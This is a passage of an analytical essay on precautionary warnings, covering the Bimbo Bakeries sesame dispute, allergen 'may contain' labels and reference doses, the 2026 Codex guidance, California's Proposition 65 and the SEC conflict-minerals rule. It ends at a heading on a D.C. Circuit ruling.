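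In a warning letter of 17 June 2024, *Bimbo Bakeries USA, Inc. MARCS-CMS 672140* (2024), the FDA told the company that these products were misbranded because a label that lists an ingredient the product does not contain is false or misleading. It also said that labeling is no substitute for controls on cross-contact. In a public notice about the case, the FDA (2024) accepted that a "may contain" statement could be truthful where low levels of an allergen remain despite strong controls.

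Bimbo Bakeries USA replied on 1 July. Its *Response to Warning Letter CMS Case #672140* (2024) describes how the company moved some products to other sites and created dedicated lines "where feasible", but still regularly found potentially significant traces of sesame in plain bread from shared lines. The company then settled on three kinds of label.

| Where Bimbo bakes the bread | Sesame in the recipe | Label |
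|---|---|---|
| On a line that also makes sesame products | Yes, added by Bimbo | Lists sesame |
| On a separate line in a bakery that uses sesame | No | "Made in a bakery that may also use sesame" |
| On the Phoenix bread line, under a name that other bakeries use for bread with sesame | No | Lists sesame |

Bimbo defended the Phoenix labels with the example of an allergic customer in Arizona who learns from an accurate label that a loaf is safe, and stops checking. While travelling, the customer buys what looks like the same loaf from a bakery that adds sesame, and has a reaction. Bimbo argued that a uniform national label would prevent this but a "may contain" warning would not, because some allergic people buy products that carry one.

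The danger to the traveller is real, but Bimbo partly created it by choosing to sell two recipes under one name. It could have given the Phoenix loaves a different name or wrapper. The uniform label also leads allergic customers in Arizona to pass over bread they could safely eat. Because the nationwide data come from ingredient lists, some of the additions that Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues counted may also exist only on the label.

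Bimbo corrected its nut labels, which now list only hazelnut, but refused to change its sesame labels. The refusal became public in October 2024, after CSPI obtained the company's letter through a freedom-of-information request. Bimbo then confirmed its position to the Associated Press, whose report ABC News published as *Bakery that makes Sara Lee and Entenmann's pushes back on FDA sesame*. The FDA, whose powers range from recalls to fines and criminal charges, declined to comment. CSPI's Sarah Sorscher said it was unusual for such a large company to be "calling the FDA's bluff".

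The dispute appears to be unresolved. The FDA's public entry for the warning letter includes no close-out letter, which the agency issues when it is satisfied that a firm has corrected its violations. In February 2026 the agency held a *Virtual Public Meeting and Listening Session on Food Allergen Thresholds* (2026) to consider how much of an allergen is too little to matter. Dell had said that setting such a threshold would probably make added sesame unnecessary.

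Bimbo could also satisfy the FDA's objection by adding sesame to the Phoenix loaves. The label would then be true and the company compliant, but no allergic customer would be better off. The rule against declaring an absent ingredient has a good purpose, since without it a cautious firm could list all nine allergens on everything it sells. But a baker who wants the legal safety of declaring sesame therefore has to add some. According to Keller and Heckman, some bakers did so because they thought "may contain" was too weak a warning for the risk, and the FDA would allow the stronger one only if the bread contained sesame.

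### Bakers who kept sesame out

Other firms chose to certify. The members of Congress who wrote to the bakers praised fourteen brands that had confirmed their facilities were free of sesame, and Califf reported that some manufacturers had set aside buildings, areas or equipment for sesame-free production. None of these firms has publicly explained its costs, so we can only infer their reasons by comparing them with the firms that added sesame.

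Canyon Bakehouse, a gluten-free brand, is the most useful comparison because Flowers Foods owns it. Flowers added sesame to its ordinary buns while Canyon's breads, buns and bagels stayed free of it, so a difference in law or corporate attitude can't explain the choice. Canyon's customers already read labels closely and buy the brand because of what it leaves out. They are more likely than most to notice added sesame, and declaring it would lose the company more of their business.

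Proving that bread is free of sesame also costs much less in a bakery that has none. Keller and Heckman noted that the fourteen brands had dedicated facilities, and took this as a sign that ordinary controls are not enough to keep sesame out of plain bread in a shared plant. To keep sesame out of the plant, a baker with a single seeded product would have to drop it or make it elsewhere. Moving it was often impractical for Bimbo, because fresh bread has to be baked within reach of the shop, so each regional bakery makes many products.

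Olive Garden reversed its decision. Allergic Living's *Olive Garden Hailed for Switch to Sesame-Free Breadsticks* (2023) reports that by October 2023 the chain had found suppliers of sesame-free breadsticks for all of its nearly 900 restaurants. Its parent company said it had always intended to find alternatives. The chain serves more than 500 million breadsticks a year, according to The Takeout's *Did Olive Garden Really Change Its Iconic Breadsticks?*, so bakers can supply sesame-free bread in very large amounts when a customer insists. This weakens Chick-fil-A's claim about supply but doesn't refute it, because hamburger buns often come with seeds and breadsticks usually don't, so a sesame-free line for buns may be harder to find. Olive Garden also had a famous product to protect and had received complaints about it by name, whereas few people know which bakery made the bread in a school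 canteen.

Firms that leave sesame off the label still risk being wrong. On 22 October 2026, the supermarket chain WinCo Foods recalled its own-brand hoagie rolls over undeclared sesame, according to the FDA's *WinCo Foods LLC Issues Allergy Alert on Undeclared Sesame in Hoagie Rolls* (2026).

### When the declaration changes the product

Most over-warning does not change the hazard. A bank that reports an innocent payment, for example, does not turn it into money laundering. But a baker who adds sesame to bread in order to declare it creates the hazard, and the usual test of whether declarations track risk will not detect this because the label is accurate.

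Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shared line leaves traces of sesame in five of every hundred plain buns. If the baker prints "may contain sesame" on all of them, the warning is needless for 95, and a shopper learns little from it. If the baker instead adds sesame flour to all of them and declares it, every label is correct. The labels would then score perfectly on a measure of how well they separate risky products from safe ones, even though the baker has made the 95 safe buns unsafe for people with sesame allergies.

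The effect on allergic people depends on whether they read the label. Those who always do are safer than they were with unlabeled traces because they will avoid all hundred buns, though they lose a food they might have eaten. Those who don't used to face a 5 per cent chance of a trace and now get sesame every time. Keller and Heckman reported that people were eating familiar products without checking for a new recipe, and so were eating more sesame. Children are especially exposed at school, where they may never see the package. Sesame flour adds to the risk because, unlike the seeds, it is invisible in the bread.

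There is less evidence so far for CSPI's fear that bakers would do the same with peanuts and milk. Sesame was unusually well suited to the tactic because it is very hard to clean up, few customers are allergic to it, and a little sesame flour is unlikely to change how bread tastes or looks. Bakers would lose more sales by adding an allergen that more people avoid, and they would have less reason to add one that is easier to remove. Kellogg's use of peanut flour shows that these differences don't rule out the tactic.

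## "May contain" labels and the move to thresholds

Most food makers that cannot keep an allergen out of a product print a warning such as "may contain nuts" and go on selling the same food, unlike the American bakers who added sesame to their recipes. In most countries this warning is voluntary, and no law sets how likely or how large the contamination must be before a firm may use it. The warning adds no duties, because firms have to control cross-contact either way. The cost of declaring, *D*, is little more than the cost of printing and the sales lost to customers put off by the warning.

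### Why the warnings spread

For a European manufacturer, the main legal danger was leaving the warning off. Under the product liability directive of 1985, which was in force while these labels spread, a producer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and courts consider how the producer presented it. A customer who has a severe reaction to a hidden trace of peanut can argue that the packet gave no warning. The producer can hardly reply that a warning would have cost too much, because a line of print is cheap and a court has no good way to measure the harm that one more needless warning does to everyone else.

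Printing the warning helps the producer by lowering the level of safety a buyer can expect, although the directive doesn't let producers exclude their liability. An injured customer could still complain that "may contain" is too vague, but that complaint would probably fail while nobody knew what amount was harmful, because the customer could not point to a better warning. The law therefore penalised producers for leaving out a warning but not for warning unnecessarily, much as Takáts found with the fines on American banks.

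Some courts might be stricter. In a 2001 case about blood infected with hepatitis C, an English judge ruled that the blood was defective and refused to consider whether anyone could have avoided the infection. A court that followed this reasoning could hold a food maker liable for any trace of an allergen, however well it cleaned, unless the public had accepted the risk, and a warning is the obvious way to get the public to accept it.

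Japan's government saw the same incentive and banned the "may contain" wording. According to *"May Contain" Allergen Statements* (Soon and Manning, 2017), it reasoned that some manufacturers would use such labels to escape liability. Japanese firms may still give a similar warning, that their plant also makes products with the allergen.

Warnings also pass down the supply chain. If a biscuit maker's flour supplier can't rule out soy, the biscuit maker can't either, even if it never handles soy. One label in Soon and Manning's collection warns of traces of wheat and barley "due to farming practices". If a supplier's warning gives no amount, the next firm can't use it to calculate how much allergen its own product might contain. A firm that buys twenty ingredients may find it simplest to repeat every warning it receives.

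Small firms also struggle to show that their cleaning works. A line that handles powders may not tolerate water, and dry cleaning can leave residue. Businesses told Britain's Food Standards Agency (FSA) that consumer safety was the main reason for their approach to warnings, according to a paper to the agency's board (FSA, 2025). But they complained about the resources needed for risk assessment and dedicated lines, tests that react to the wrong food, and not knowing what good practice looks like. The agency spoke to fairly few firms and doesn't present their views as representative.

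Soon and Manning describe how some firms print a warning on a product they know carries no risk of contamination, because they expect customers to be confused if they can't find one. These firms add warnings because warnings are already common.

### What testing would cost a small firm

To price the alternative, Soon and Manning imagine a small company that makes a peanut, raisin and milk chocolate bar and plans to make a chia seed and raisin bar on the same line. It has to decide whether to warn about peanut and milk on the new bar. One batch is 5,000 bars of 100 grams each and uses $2,500 of ingredients and packaging. For each allergen, the company runs two swab tests at $9.70 each and two tests that measure the amount of protein at $4.26 each. Testing for both allergens costs $55.84 a batch, or about 1.1 cents a bar. An online calculator that turns the results into a label costs roughly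 another $750 a year.

In the example, the tests find peanut but no milk above the limit. The company prints a peanut warning and leaves out the milk one. If it had printed both without testing, people allergic only to milk would have avoided a bar they could eat.

Testing costs about a cent a bar, but the warning costs even less. If the company earns 50 cents on each bar (an invented figure), a clean result has to bring in 112 extra sales, or 2.2 per cent of the batch, to pay for the kits. If only half the batches pass, each clean one has to bring in extra sales of about 4.5 per cent. According to Soon and Manning, 1 to 2 per cent of adults and 5 to 8 per cent of children in Western countries have a food allergy, and only some of them avoid peanut or milk. A firm that sells mainly to families might recover the money, but many others would not.

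The sum also omits several costs. It includes no staff time, and it prices the protein tests singly, as if the firm could use up the rest of each kit. Four tests per allergen on half a tonne of bars could easily miss a stray piece of peanut, so the firm would still bear some risk of a claim after a clean result. The benefits go mostly to allergic families and health services, so the firm would collect little of their value. Soon and Manning describe these benefits but do not estimate what they are worth in money.

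### What buyers learn from a warning

Researchers have repeatedly tested foods with these warnings to see whether they contain the named allergen. Soon and Manning gathered the results, and the main ones follow.

| Allergen in the warning | Survey published | Products tested | Products with the allergen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut | 2007 | 179 | 13 (7%) |
| Peanut | 2007 | 544 | 96 (18%) |
| Peanut | 2010 | 112 | 5 (4%) |
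| Peanut | 2011 | 75 | 5 (7%) |
| Peanut | 2013 | 38 | 2 (5%) |
| Peanut | 2013 | 186 | 16 (9%) |
| Hazelnut | 2007 | 526 | 75 (14%) |
| Milk | 2010 | 59 | 6 (10%) |
| Milk | 2010 | 81 | 34 (42%) |
| Gluten | 2015 | 53 | 23 (43%) |

In most of the peanut surveys, more than nine in ten products with a warning had no detectable peanut. Remington and colleagues, for example, found it in 16 of 186 products. Milk and gluten were detected more often in products with warnings about them. These rates probably understate how many production lines have a problem, because a warning covers everything a line makes and a survey tests only a few packets. A detectable trace may also be too small to harm anyone, so the rates overstate the danger in the packets that tested positive.

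To judge how informative a warning is, a buyer also needs to know how often foods without one contain the allergen, and there is much less evidence on that. In 2003 Vadas and Perelman reported finding peanut in nearly 31 per cent of Western European chocolate bars that did not declare it, and in 62 per cent of Eastern European ones. Chocolate is hard to keep free of allergens, so comparing these figures with the table does not show that foods with warnings are less likely to contain the allergen. But the figures do show that the absence of a warning did not certify a food as safe. The maker might have controlled the allergen or might never have thought about it.

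Hefle and colleagues surveyed American consumers with food allergies in their households and found that 85 per cent heeded "may contain" warnings in 2003, but only 75 per cent did in 2006. Two surveys can't establish why, but the drop is what one would expect if people discount a warning they see everywhere, even when they have a strong reason to read it.

The wording mattered too. In 2006, 75 per cent said they would not buy a food labelled "may contain" their allergen, but only 64 per cent said the same of a food labelled as made in a facility that also processes it. Shoppers evidently treated the second phrase as the milder warning. Firms choose freely between the phrases, however, so the difference in wording may reflect the label designer's preference rather than a difference in risk.

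A 2015 British survey, sent to 5,000 subscribers to a newsletter on "free from" foods, suggests that the labels conveyed little even to an interested audience. Of those who answered, 45 per cent were totally confused by "may contain", 36 per cent thought the product would contain the allergen, and 19 per cent paid no attention to the label. Allergy charities told the FSA that many people believe the warnings are more tightly regulated than they are.

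### From a food challenge to an action level

Reformers proposed that a warning should mean that a portion may contain more than a stated amount of the allergen. They start from a reference dose, the amount below which nearly all allergic people have no reaction or only a mild one. According to the Allergen Bureau's *VITAL 4.0 Summary and FAQ* (2024), a panel of scientists and clinicians has recommended reference doses since 2011 for VITAL, a voluntary labelling programme that began in Australia and New Zealand.

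Researchers derive a reference dose in four steps.

1. Doctors give allergic volunteers increasing amounts of the allergen, hidden in other food. In the best trials the volunteers also eat dummy portions, and neither they nor the staff know which is which.
2. The doctors record the dose at which each volunteer first has an objective symptom, meaning one that an observer can see, such as a rash.
3. Statisticians fit a curve to these doses, which estimates the share of allergic people who react at each amount.
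4. A regulator or expert panel picks a share, usually 1 or 5 per cent, and reads the matching dose off the curve.

Peanut has by far the best data, with more than 3,000 blinded challenges. *Peanut Can Be Used as a Reference Allergen for Hazard Characterization* (Turner, Patel and colleagues, 2022) puts the dose at which 5 per cent of peanut-allergic people react at 2.1 milligrams of peanut protein, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 4.6. That is about 8 milligrams of whole peanut, a small fraction of one nut. Soon and Manning list smaller studies that put the same dose between 1.5 and 6.4 milligrams of protein, so the pooled figure is more reliable than any one trial's but still not exact.

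People react to the amount they swallow, while laboratories usually report a concentration. The reference dose therefore has to be divided by the size of a portion, and the result is the action level:

action level = reference dose ÷ portion size.

The chia seed bar weighs 100 grams, or 0.1 kilograms, so with a reference dose of 2.1 milligrams, its action level is 2.1 ÷ 0.1 = 21 milligrams of peanut protein per kilogram. If a test finds 8 milligrams per kilogram, one bar holds 0.8 milligrams and needs no warning. At the same concentration, a 300-gram ready meal holds 2.4 milligrams, which is above the reference dose, so it needs a warning. Japan instead applies a single limit of 10 milligrams of protein per kilogram to every food. This is easier to enforce but allows a larger dose in a larger portion.

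The choice of share matters as much as the arithmetic. An earlier VITAL reference dose for peanut, set so that about 1 per cent would react, was 0.2 milligrams. It would give the chia bar an action level of 2 milligrams per kilogram, and the bar with 8 would carry a warning. (Soon and Manning's example uses a limit of 1, which fits a 200-gram portion, twice the weight of their bar.)

The calculation also assumes that the allergen is evenly mixed. The imaginary company chops peanuts on its line, and a 40-milligram fragment contains about 10 milligrams of protein. Someone who ate the bar with that fragment would get nearly five times the reference dose, even if the average for the batch was far below the action level. For this reason, users of the VITAL calculator enter whether a contaminant comes as particles or disperses.

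### What it took to replace "absent"

Every test has a smallest amount it can detect, so a laboratory cannot show that a food contains no peanut at all, but it can show that samples contain less than 21 milligrams per kilogram. The reformers therefore replaced "absent" with "below a stated amount", a claim that firms could support with evidence and inspectors could check.

The claim depends first on a dose that laboratories can measure. According to the FSA, no effective method exists for measuring some major allergens at the 1 per cent dose, while tests for the 5 per cent dose are more widely available. COT, the British government's advisory committee on toxicity, says the international experts based their recommended doses on the 5 per cent figure. Their dose for peanut is about ten times the older VITAL dose. Absence became easier to prove partly because regulators were willing to accept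 a larger amount.

They could defend that choice only because they had data on harm. Turner and colleagues estimate that if 1,000 people with peanut allergy each ate the 5 per cent dose, about 50 would have objective symptoms and 2.3 would have anaphylaxis, a reaction that affects breathing or circulation. At least 80 per cent of those anaphylactic reactions would be mild and pass without treatment, and adrenaline would resolve nearly all the others. The researchers estimate fewer than one death per million such exposures and know of no recorded cases.

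The FSA describes reactions at this dose as mild to moderate, with no reports of severe ones. That sounds more reassuring than 2.3 cases of anaphylaxis per thousand, mostly because doctors classify a reaction as anaphylaxis by the organs involved, and many cases are not severe. The rate of reactions per product eaten should also be far below 5 per cent, because most packets contain no allergen or much less than the limit.

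The evidence is weaker for allergens other than peanut. A 2015 study of sesame doses drew on 35 people. Turner and colleagues propose using peanut as the model for other allergens because they found no sign that the others cause worse reactions at comparable doses. That is a reasonable stopgap, but with so few food challenges, a somewhat higher rate of anaphylaxis could have been missed. Doctors have also often kept the most sensitive patients out of these trials for safety. The FSA accepts that some people are so sensitive that no warning system will protect them adequately. Charities told the agency that these people may cook for themselves or buy specialist products.

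Gluten fits the method less well, because coeliac disease causes damage through repeated exposure over years, so a single challenge reveals little. The Allergen Bureau reports that experts meeting in November 2025 nevertheless recommended a reference dose of 4 milligrams. That dose can conflict with the existing "gluten-free" standard, which is a fixed concentration of 20 milligrams per kilogram. A 50-gram snack could contain up to 80 milligrams per kilogram without a warning, while a 400-gram meal would need a warning above 10 milligrams per kilogram, even though it would still qualify as gluten-free up to 20.

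Even for food, thresholds work best where a harmful dose can be measured and a doctor can observe its effects. Nobody has yet found a comparable dose for the uplift an AI model gives.

### The Codex guidance of July 2026

On 7 July 2026 the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, adopted guidelines built on this method. A firm first has to reduce cross-contact through good practice and then assess the remaining risk, according to *Global food safety standards body Codex agrees on new guidance*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The assessment starts with a qualitative review of ingredients and processes, and the firm can add measurements. The firm should then warn only if the amount of allergen exceeds the action level, according to Kerry's *Codex Adopts New Guidance for "May Contains" Labelling* (2026).

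The second half of that rule is the larger change. Before the guidelines, a firm with good hygiene could warn about a remote risk and be praised for its caution. The guidelines treat that warning as a mistake, and laboratory tests can help to show that it is one.

FAO's *No more going nuts on food allergen labelling* also reports the experts' view that good practice can almost eliminate cross-contact, though the American bakers who kept finding sesame in plain bread would disagree.

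*Precautionary Allergen Labelling and Allergen Thresholds* (Sudworth, 2024) put the proposal to the FSA's board, whose members accepted most of its principles but doubted that they had seen enough evidence for the 5 per cent dose. FSA staff recommended supporting it in December 2025. They argued that a lower threshold would put warnings on more products and restrict choice, and that a warning for every risk above zero would appear on nearly everything and be meaningless. They also offered the board two fallbacks: to negotiate for countries' freedom to use the 1 per cent doses, or to enter a formal reservation.

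Thailand objected that making the reference dose the sole criterion may be impractical for small businesses, according to Keller and Heckman's *CODEX ALIMENTARIUS*. It also said that the available tests are largely proprietary, are hard to obtain and work differently from food to food. Two months earlier, Leprêtre reports, the Codex labeling committee had confirmed that several suitable test methods exist. But a method that exists in a commercial laboratory in Europe may be of little use to a small noodle factory, and the committee itself asked FAO and the World Health Organization to consider requests for training.

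EFA (2026), a European federation of allergy patients, pressed for firmer language, with "shall" in place of "should" in several passages, including the one on when to use a warning. Either way, Codex texts don't bind anyone directly. Governments can decline to adopt them or set stricter limits. But the World Trade Organization uses them as a reference in disputes, so a country that departs from them may have to produce evidence. The European Commission has announced that it will harmonise these warnings across the EU, and Henderson (2026), in *Codex Adopts Internationally Harmonized Precautionary Allergen Labeling at CAC49*, reports that Britain and the United States have also begun discussing national versions.

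It is too early to know whether there will be fewer warnings. The FSA expects some products to lose theirs but could not estimate how many. It also heard that a clear standard might lead firms that have never used warnings to start, and suppliers to pass on more information about contamination. Some of the new warnings would be accurate and overdue. Britain has no baseline count of the labels to measure these changes against, but the FSA has proposed creating one.

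Much will depend on liability, which the guidelines do not address. A firm that tests its bars, finds them below the action level and removes the warning has done what Codex recommends. If an unusually sensitive customer then has a severe reaction, it is unclear whether a European court would accept compliance with a voluntary guideline as proof that the bar was not defective. Until legislators or courts settle that, a cautious lawyer may still advise the firm to keep the warning.

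## California's chemical warnings and the conflict-minerals rule

California used doses to decide when a firm must warn long before Codex did. Voters passed Proposition 65 on 4 November 1986, according to Fortin, in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*. The law has the state keep a list of chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm, which now has more than 900 entries. A business with at least ten employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly exposes anyone in California to a listed chemical. A small enough exposure needs no warning, but a business that is sued has to prove its exposure qualified.

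### The dose that excuses a warning

For a carcinogen, the business must show that the exposure poses "no significant risk". State regulations define this as at most one extra cancer case among 100,000 people who take in the same amount every day for 70 years. For a chemical that harms reproduction, the exposure must be no more than a thousandth of the dose that has no observable effect.

State scientists have published these doses, called safe-harbour levels, for about 300 chemicals. For a carcinogen they start from its potency, an estimate of how much the lifetime risk of cancer rises with each milligram a person takes in daily per kilogram of body weight. Then

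dose = (1/100,000) × body weight ÷ potency.

Acrylamide, which forms when starchy food browns, has a potency of 4.5 in the state's calculation. For a 70-kilogram person, the dose comes to 0.16 micrograms a day, which the state rounds to 0.2. A portion of French fries can easily contain 100 times as much. The potency usually comes from tests on animals given high doses, so the resulting dose is much less certain than a reference dose for an allergen, which comes from tests on people.

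A published limit still saves a firm a lot of work. The firm has to measure the chemical in its product and estimate how much a typical customer consumes, but it doesn't have to do the toxicology. A firm whose product is over the limit, or whose chemical has no published limit, must make its own scientific case. Starbucks and other coffee sellers tried this with acrylamide and lost in a Los Angeles court in 2018, after eight years of litigation. They lost because they had the burden of proof, even though nobody had shown that coffee causes cancer. The following year the state exempted coffee by regulation.

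### Why the warnings spread

Most enforcement is private. Anyone can sue "in the public interest" after giving the business and public prosecutors 60 days' notice, without showing that the product injured anybody. Penalties can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. The plaintiff keeps a quarter of any penalty, and the business usually also pays the plaintiff's lawyers. In 2018 businesses settled more than 800 private cases for about $35 million, or roughly $42,000 each, according to the state attorney general's figures. About three quarters of the money went to lawyers' fees. Steptoe's *The End of Prop 65's Half-Baked Acrylamide Cancer Warning Requirement* complains of "the ease with which enforcers have been able to cash in". Steptoe takes the side of the businesses that get sued, but the settlement figures give the complaint some support.

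The law has no penalty for a needless warning. Suppose a firm estimates a 1% chance each year of a claim that would cost $42,000 to settle. Leaving off the warning then costs it an average of $420 a year, and adding a line of print to packaging it already buys may cost less. A clean test result doesn't remove this expected cost, because a plaintiff can dispute the firm's estimate of how much people consume, and defending a correct answer can cost more than settling. The last term in the decision rule *D* > *K*/*q* + *mL* covers only certificates that turn out to be wrong, so it omits the cost of suits over correct ones, which Californian firms also have to budget for.

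Warnings went up in parking garages, hotels and amusement parks, and on furniture and kitchenware. From 2018, a new short form let a firm put "Cancer" and a web address on a label without naming any chemical, so it could warn without knowing what its product contained. The state's environmental health office later concluded that firms were using the form this way to protect themselves from lawsuits. Since 1 January 2025 a short warning has had to name at least one chemical, though firms may use the old form until 1 January 2028. Under the new rule, a cautious firm can still name a likely chemical without testing for it, but it has to consider what its product might contain.

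### Over-warning and reformulation

Lisa Robinson, Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser argued in 2016 that labels of this kind give the same warning for small risks as for large ones. About 40,000 of every 100,000 Americans get cancer during their lives, and a product just over the limit would raise that to 40,001. A product a thousand times over the limit may carry the same warning. Even if every firm tested honestly and warned only when it had to, shoppers would learn little from the label about the size of the risk.

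The best defence of the law is that firms change their products to avoid the label. In 2008 Frito-Lay and other makers settled a case with the attorney general by agreeing to cut the acrylamide in their potato crisps to 275 micrograms per kilogram. A 28-gram bag at that level still contains 7.7 micrograms, nearly 40 times the safe-harbour dose, so the settlement in effect set a looser threshold that the companies could meet. The legal scholar Claudia Polsky and the environmental health scientist Megan Schwarzman have argued that changes like this, which shoppers never see, are the law's main achievement. Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute and Berkeley later interviewed 32 businesses, and 78 per cent said that Proposition 65 had led them to reformulate products. Firms that agree to be interviewed may not be typical, and managers have reason to describe a forced change as a responsible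 one.

Blood and urine samples provide evidence that doesn't depend on what managers say. A related study found that Americans' levels of bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics, fell by 15 per cent after California listed it. Levels of bisphenol S, a close relative that California had not yet listed, rose by 20 per cent over the same period. Publicity about bisphenol A could explain some of the fall. If firms did replace bisphenol A with bisphenol S, they avoided the label without necessarily making their products safer.

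The two bodies of evidence are consistent if the cost of a warning varies between firms. A parking garage loses no customers by putting up a sign, so its owner has no reason to measure anything. But stores could stop stocking a baby bottle that carried a warning, so for its maker *D* is high enough to justify removing the chemical. Much as with sesame, the firms that changed their products were probably those whose customers read labels.

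### The acrylamide case

Private suits over acrylamide multiplied, according to Dorsey & Whitney, and in 2019 the California Chamber of Commerce asked a federal court to stop them. The Chamber relied on the First Amendment, which restricts the government's power to make people say things. Courts apply a relaxed standard when a law makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, such as the price of a service. The government needs a much stronger justification to compel other statements.

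The trial judge blocked new suits in March 2021. The Council for Education and Research on Toxics, which had also brought the coffee case, got the block lifted temporarily, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld it on 17 March 2022. On 2 May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California made the block permanent in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*. Official bodies call acrylamide a "probable" or "likely" human carcinogen, mostly because of studies in animals. According to DLA Piper (2025), the court noted that dozens of studies of people's diets had not clearly shown a higher risk of cancer. It held that the state's warning gave customers a stronger message than the science supports.

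In 2021 the trial court had already found it unrealistic to say, as California could, that a firm is free to write a more careful warning. A business that departs from the state's wording may have to defend its own in court, and BCLP's *Ninth Circuit Upholds The Injunction Against New Cal Prop 65 Acrylamide Cases* quotes the judge on the "heavy litigation burden" this can impose. The threat of private suits, which had made the warnings so common, was therefore also one reason they were unconstitutional.

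The ruling comes close to reversing the burden of proof. Proposition 65 requires a business to warn unless it can show that the risk is insignificant, even when the science is unsettled, but this court applied the First Amendment to bar the state from compelling a warning until the science is settled. Federal courts had already rejected warnings for the weedkiller glyphosate in 2023 and for a cosmetics ingredient in 2024. The state gave notice of appeal in the acrylamide case on 2 June 2025, and the National Law Review reported that mediation was set for 3 February 2026.

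Labels that state a plain fact may also be open to legal challenge. In September 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked a New Mexico labeling rule for products that manufacturers intentionally make with PFAS, or "forever chemicals". Law360's *Judge Finds NM PFAS Label Likely Violates First Amendment* describes a preliminary finding that the state may yet overturn. A firm that adds PFAS on purpose knows without testing that they are there, so a dispute over a label can involve much more than whether the hazard is present.

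### Tracing minerals from Congo

The conflict-minerals rule requires firms to investigate where the minerals in their products came from, which is usually harder to establish than what the products contain. Once a smelter has melted ores from several mines together, a phone maker can't determine the origin of the tin in its solder by examining it.

In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to make companies report their use of tantalum, tin, tungsten and gold. It was responding to reports that armed groups in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) were funding themselves partly from these minerals. Under the SEC's rule of August 2012, a company that needs one of the four for its products must make a reasonable inquiry into the country of origin. If it has reason to believe that the minerals may come from the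 DRC or its neighbours, and may not be scrap, it must investigate further, which the rule calls due diligence. The company may still buy from anyone. Kavanagh points out in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says* that a company that finds its purchases have funded armed groups must report this but faces no penalty for it.

The SEC originally gave companies three descriptions to choose from. "DRC conflict free" required an independent audit of the company's due diligence. A company that could not make that claim had to describe its products as "not found to be 'DRC conflict free'". For two years, or four for smaller companies, a company that had investigated and still didn't know could use a milder phrase, "DRC conflict undeterminable". The time limit was sensible because it gave companies time to build up their tracing before not knowing became embarrassing.

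### What the companies reported

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, sampled the filings each year. The percentages below, from GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024), show what companies concluded from the first inquiry. The remaining companies gave no clear answer.

| Year of filing | Companies filing | Minerals may be from the region | From elsewhere or recycled | Could not tell |
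|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,321 | 4% | 26% | 67% |
| 2015 | 1,283 | 29% | 20% | 42% |
| 2016 | 1,230 | 25% | 24% | 41% |
| 2017 | 1,165 | 32% | 21% | 34% |
| 2018 | 1,117 | 38% | 18% | 27% |
| 2019 | 1,083 | 35% | 15% | 36% |
| 2020 | 1,057 | 42% | 16% | 29% |
| 2021 | 1,021 | 41% | 25% | 31% |
| 2022 | 1,005 | 35% | 15% | 41% |
| 2023 | 1,017 | 47% | 16% | 33% |

Each figure could be off by up to ten percentage points, so the small changes after 2015 mean little. The large change came in the second year, when far more companies learned that some of their minerals might have come from the Congo.

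Companies usually still could not name the country their minerals came from after doing due diligence. GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2015) found that due diligence added almost no information in the first year, when 67 per cent of all companies could not name the country of origin. Among companies that did due diligence, GAO (2016) also put the figure at 67 per cent for 2015. IR Global's *Conflict Mineral Disclosures Show Improvements in Determining Origin, GAO Says* reports that it fell to 55 per cent in 2016 and 47 per cent in 2017, but FreightWaves' *GAO releases yearly report on conflict minerals regulation compliance* gives 61 per cent for 2018. It was 53 per cent in 2022 and 62 per cent in 2023, close to the 2015 level.

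Companies seemed to know less about where their minerals came from after investigating further. In 2023, a third could not determine the origin after their first inquiry. Then 94 per cent of companies went on to due diligence, and 62 per cent of those ended without an answer, which is about 58 per cent of all companies. The final answer may need better evidence than the preliminary one. Companies also lose nothing by being cautious, and "we don't know" is the hardest answer for a campaigner or regulator to disprove.

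### Surveys and smelter audits

Nearly every company began by sending its suppliers a questionnaire. A manufacturer may have about 1,000 suppliers in many tiers, and each has to ask the one before it until the question reaches a smelter. In GAO's first sample, 19 companies got an answer from every supplier they asked, but 12 of those still could not determine the source of their minerals. Some suppliers list the origins of everything they sell to avoid working out which origins apply to each customer. The customer then receives a list of countries that may have nothing to do with its own products.

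A shared audit avoids much of this cost. Nearly all the ore for these metals has to pass through one of a limited number of smelters and refiners. Under an industry scheme, the Responsible Minerals Assurance Process, outside auditors check how smelters buy their ore, and those that meet the standard go on a published list. A manufacturer can then check the smelters in its supply chain against the list. To use invented figures, if 1,000 manufacturers each had to audit the same 300 smelters at $10,000 a visit, they would spend $3 billion in total. Auditing each smelter once through a shared scheme would cost $3 million.

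By 2023 an estimated 79 per cent of companies used data from such a programme. The audits seem to have helped companies find out whether their minerals had benefited armed groups. About 3 per cent of companies that did due diligence in 2015 could say, compared with 15 per cent in 2023, all of which said their minerals had not. Perhaps these companies had dropped the suspect smelters, as at least one told GAO it had, but companies with good news are also the most likely to announce it.

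The audits revealed less about where the minerals came from. Smelters treat their sources as trade secrets, so some audit schemes disclose only whether a source is high-risk or low-risk, and others publish one combined list of countries for all the smelters they audit. A manufacturer can therefore learn that its smelter passed an audit without learning where its tin was mined. This is probably one reason the proportion of companies unable to name the source barely changed.

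The audits can also be wrong. Many rely on schemes that tag bags of ore from approved mines, and smugglers have obtained the tags. In 2022 the campaign group Global Witness reported that the most widely used of these schemes had let through minerals from unapproved mines, including some occupied by armed groups. A November 2025 lawsuit alleges that three Chinese smelters processed smuggled Congolese ore, and all three appear on Apple's 2024 list of supply-chain partners, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's latest conflict mineral report contradicts previous complaints over their use*. Apple denies such allegations, and its filing for 2025 cites its analysis of information from third-party audit programmes, as 9to5Mac reports. That analysis is a reasonable basis for a filing, but its accuracy depends on whether the tags are reliable.

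### What the D.C. Circuit struck down

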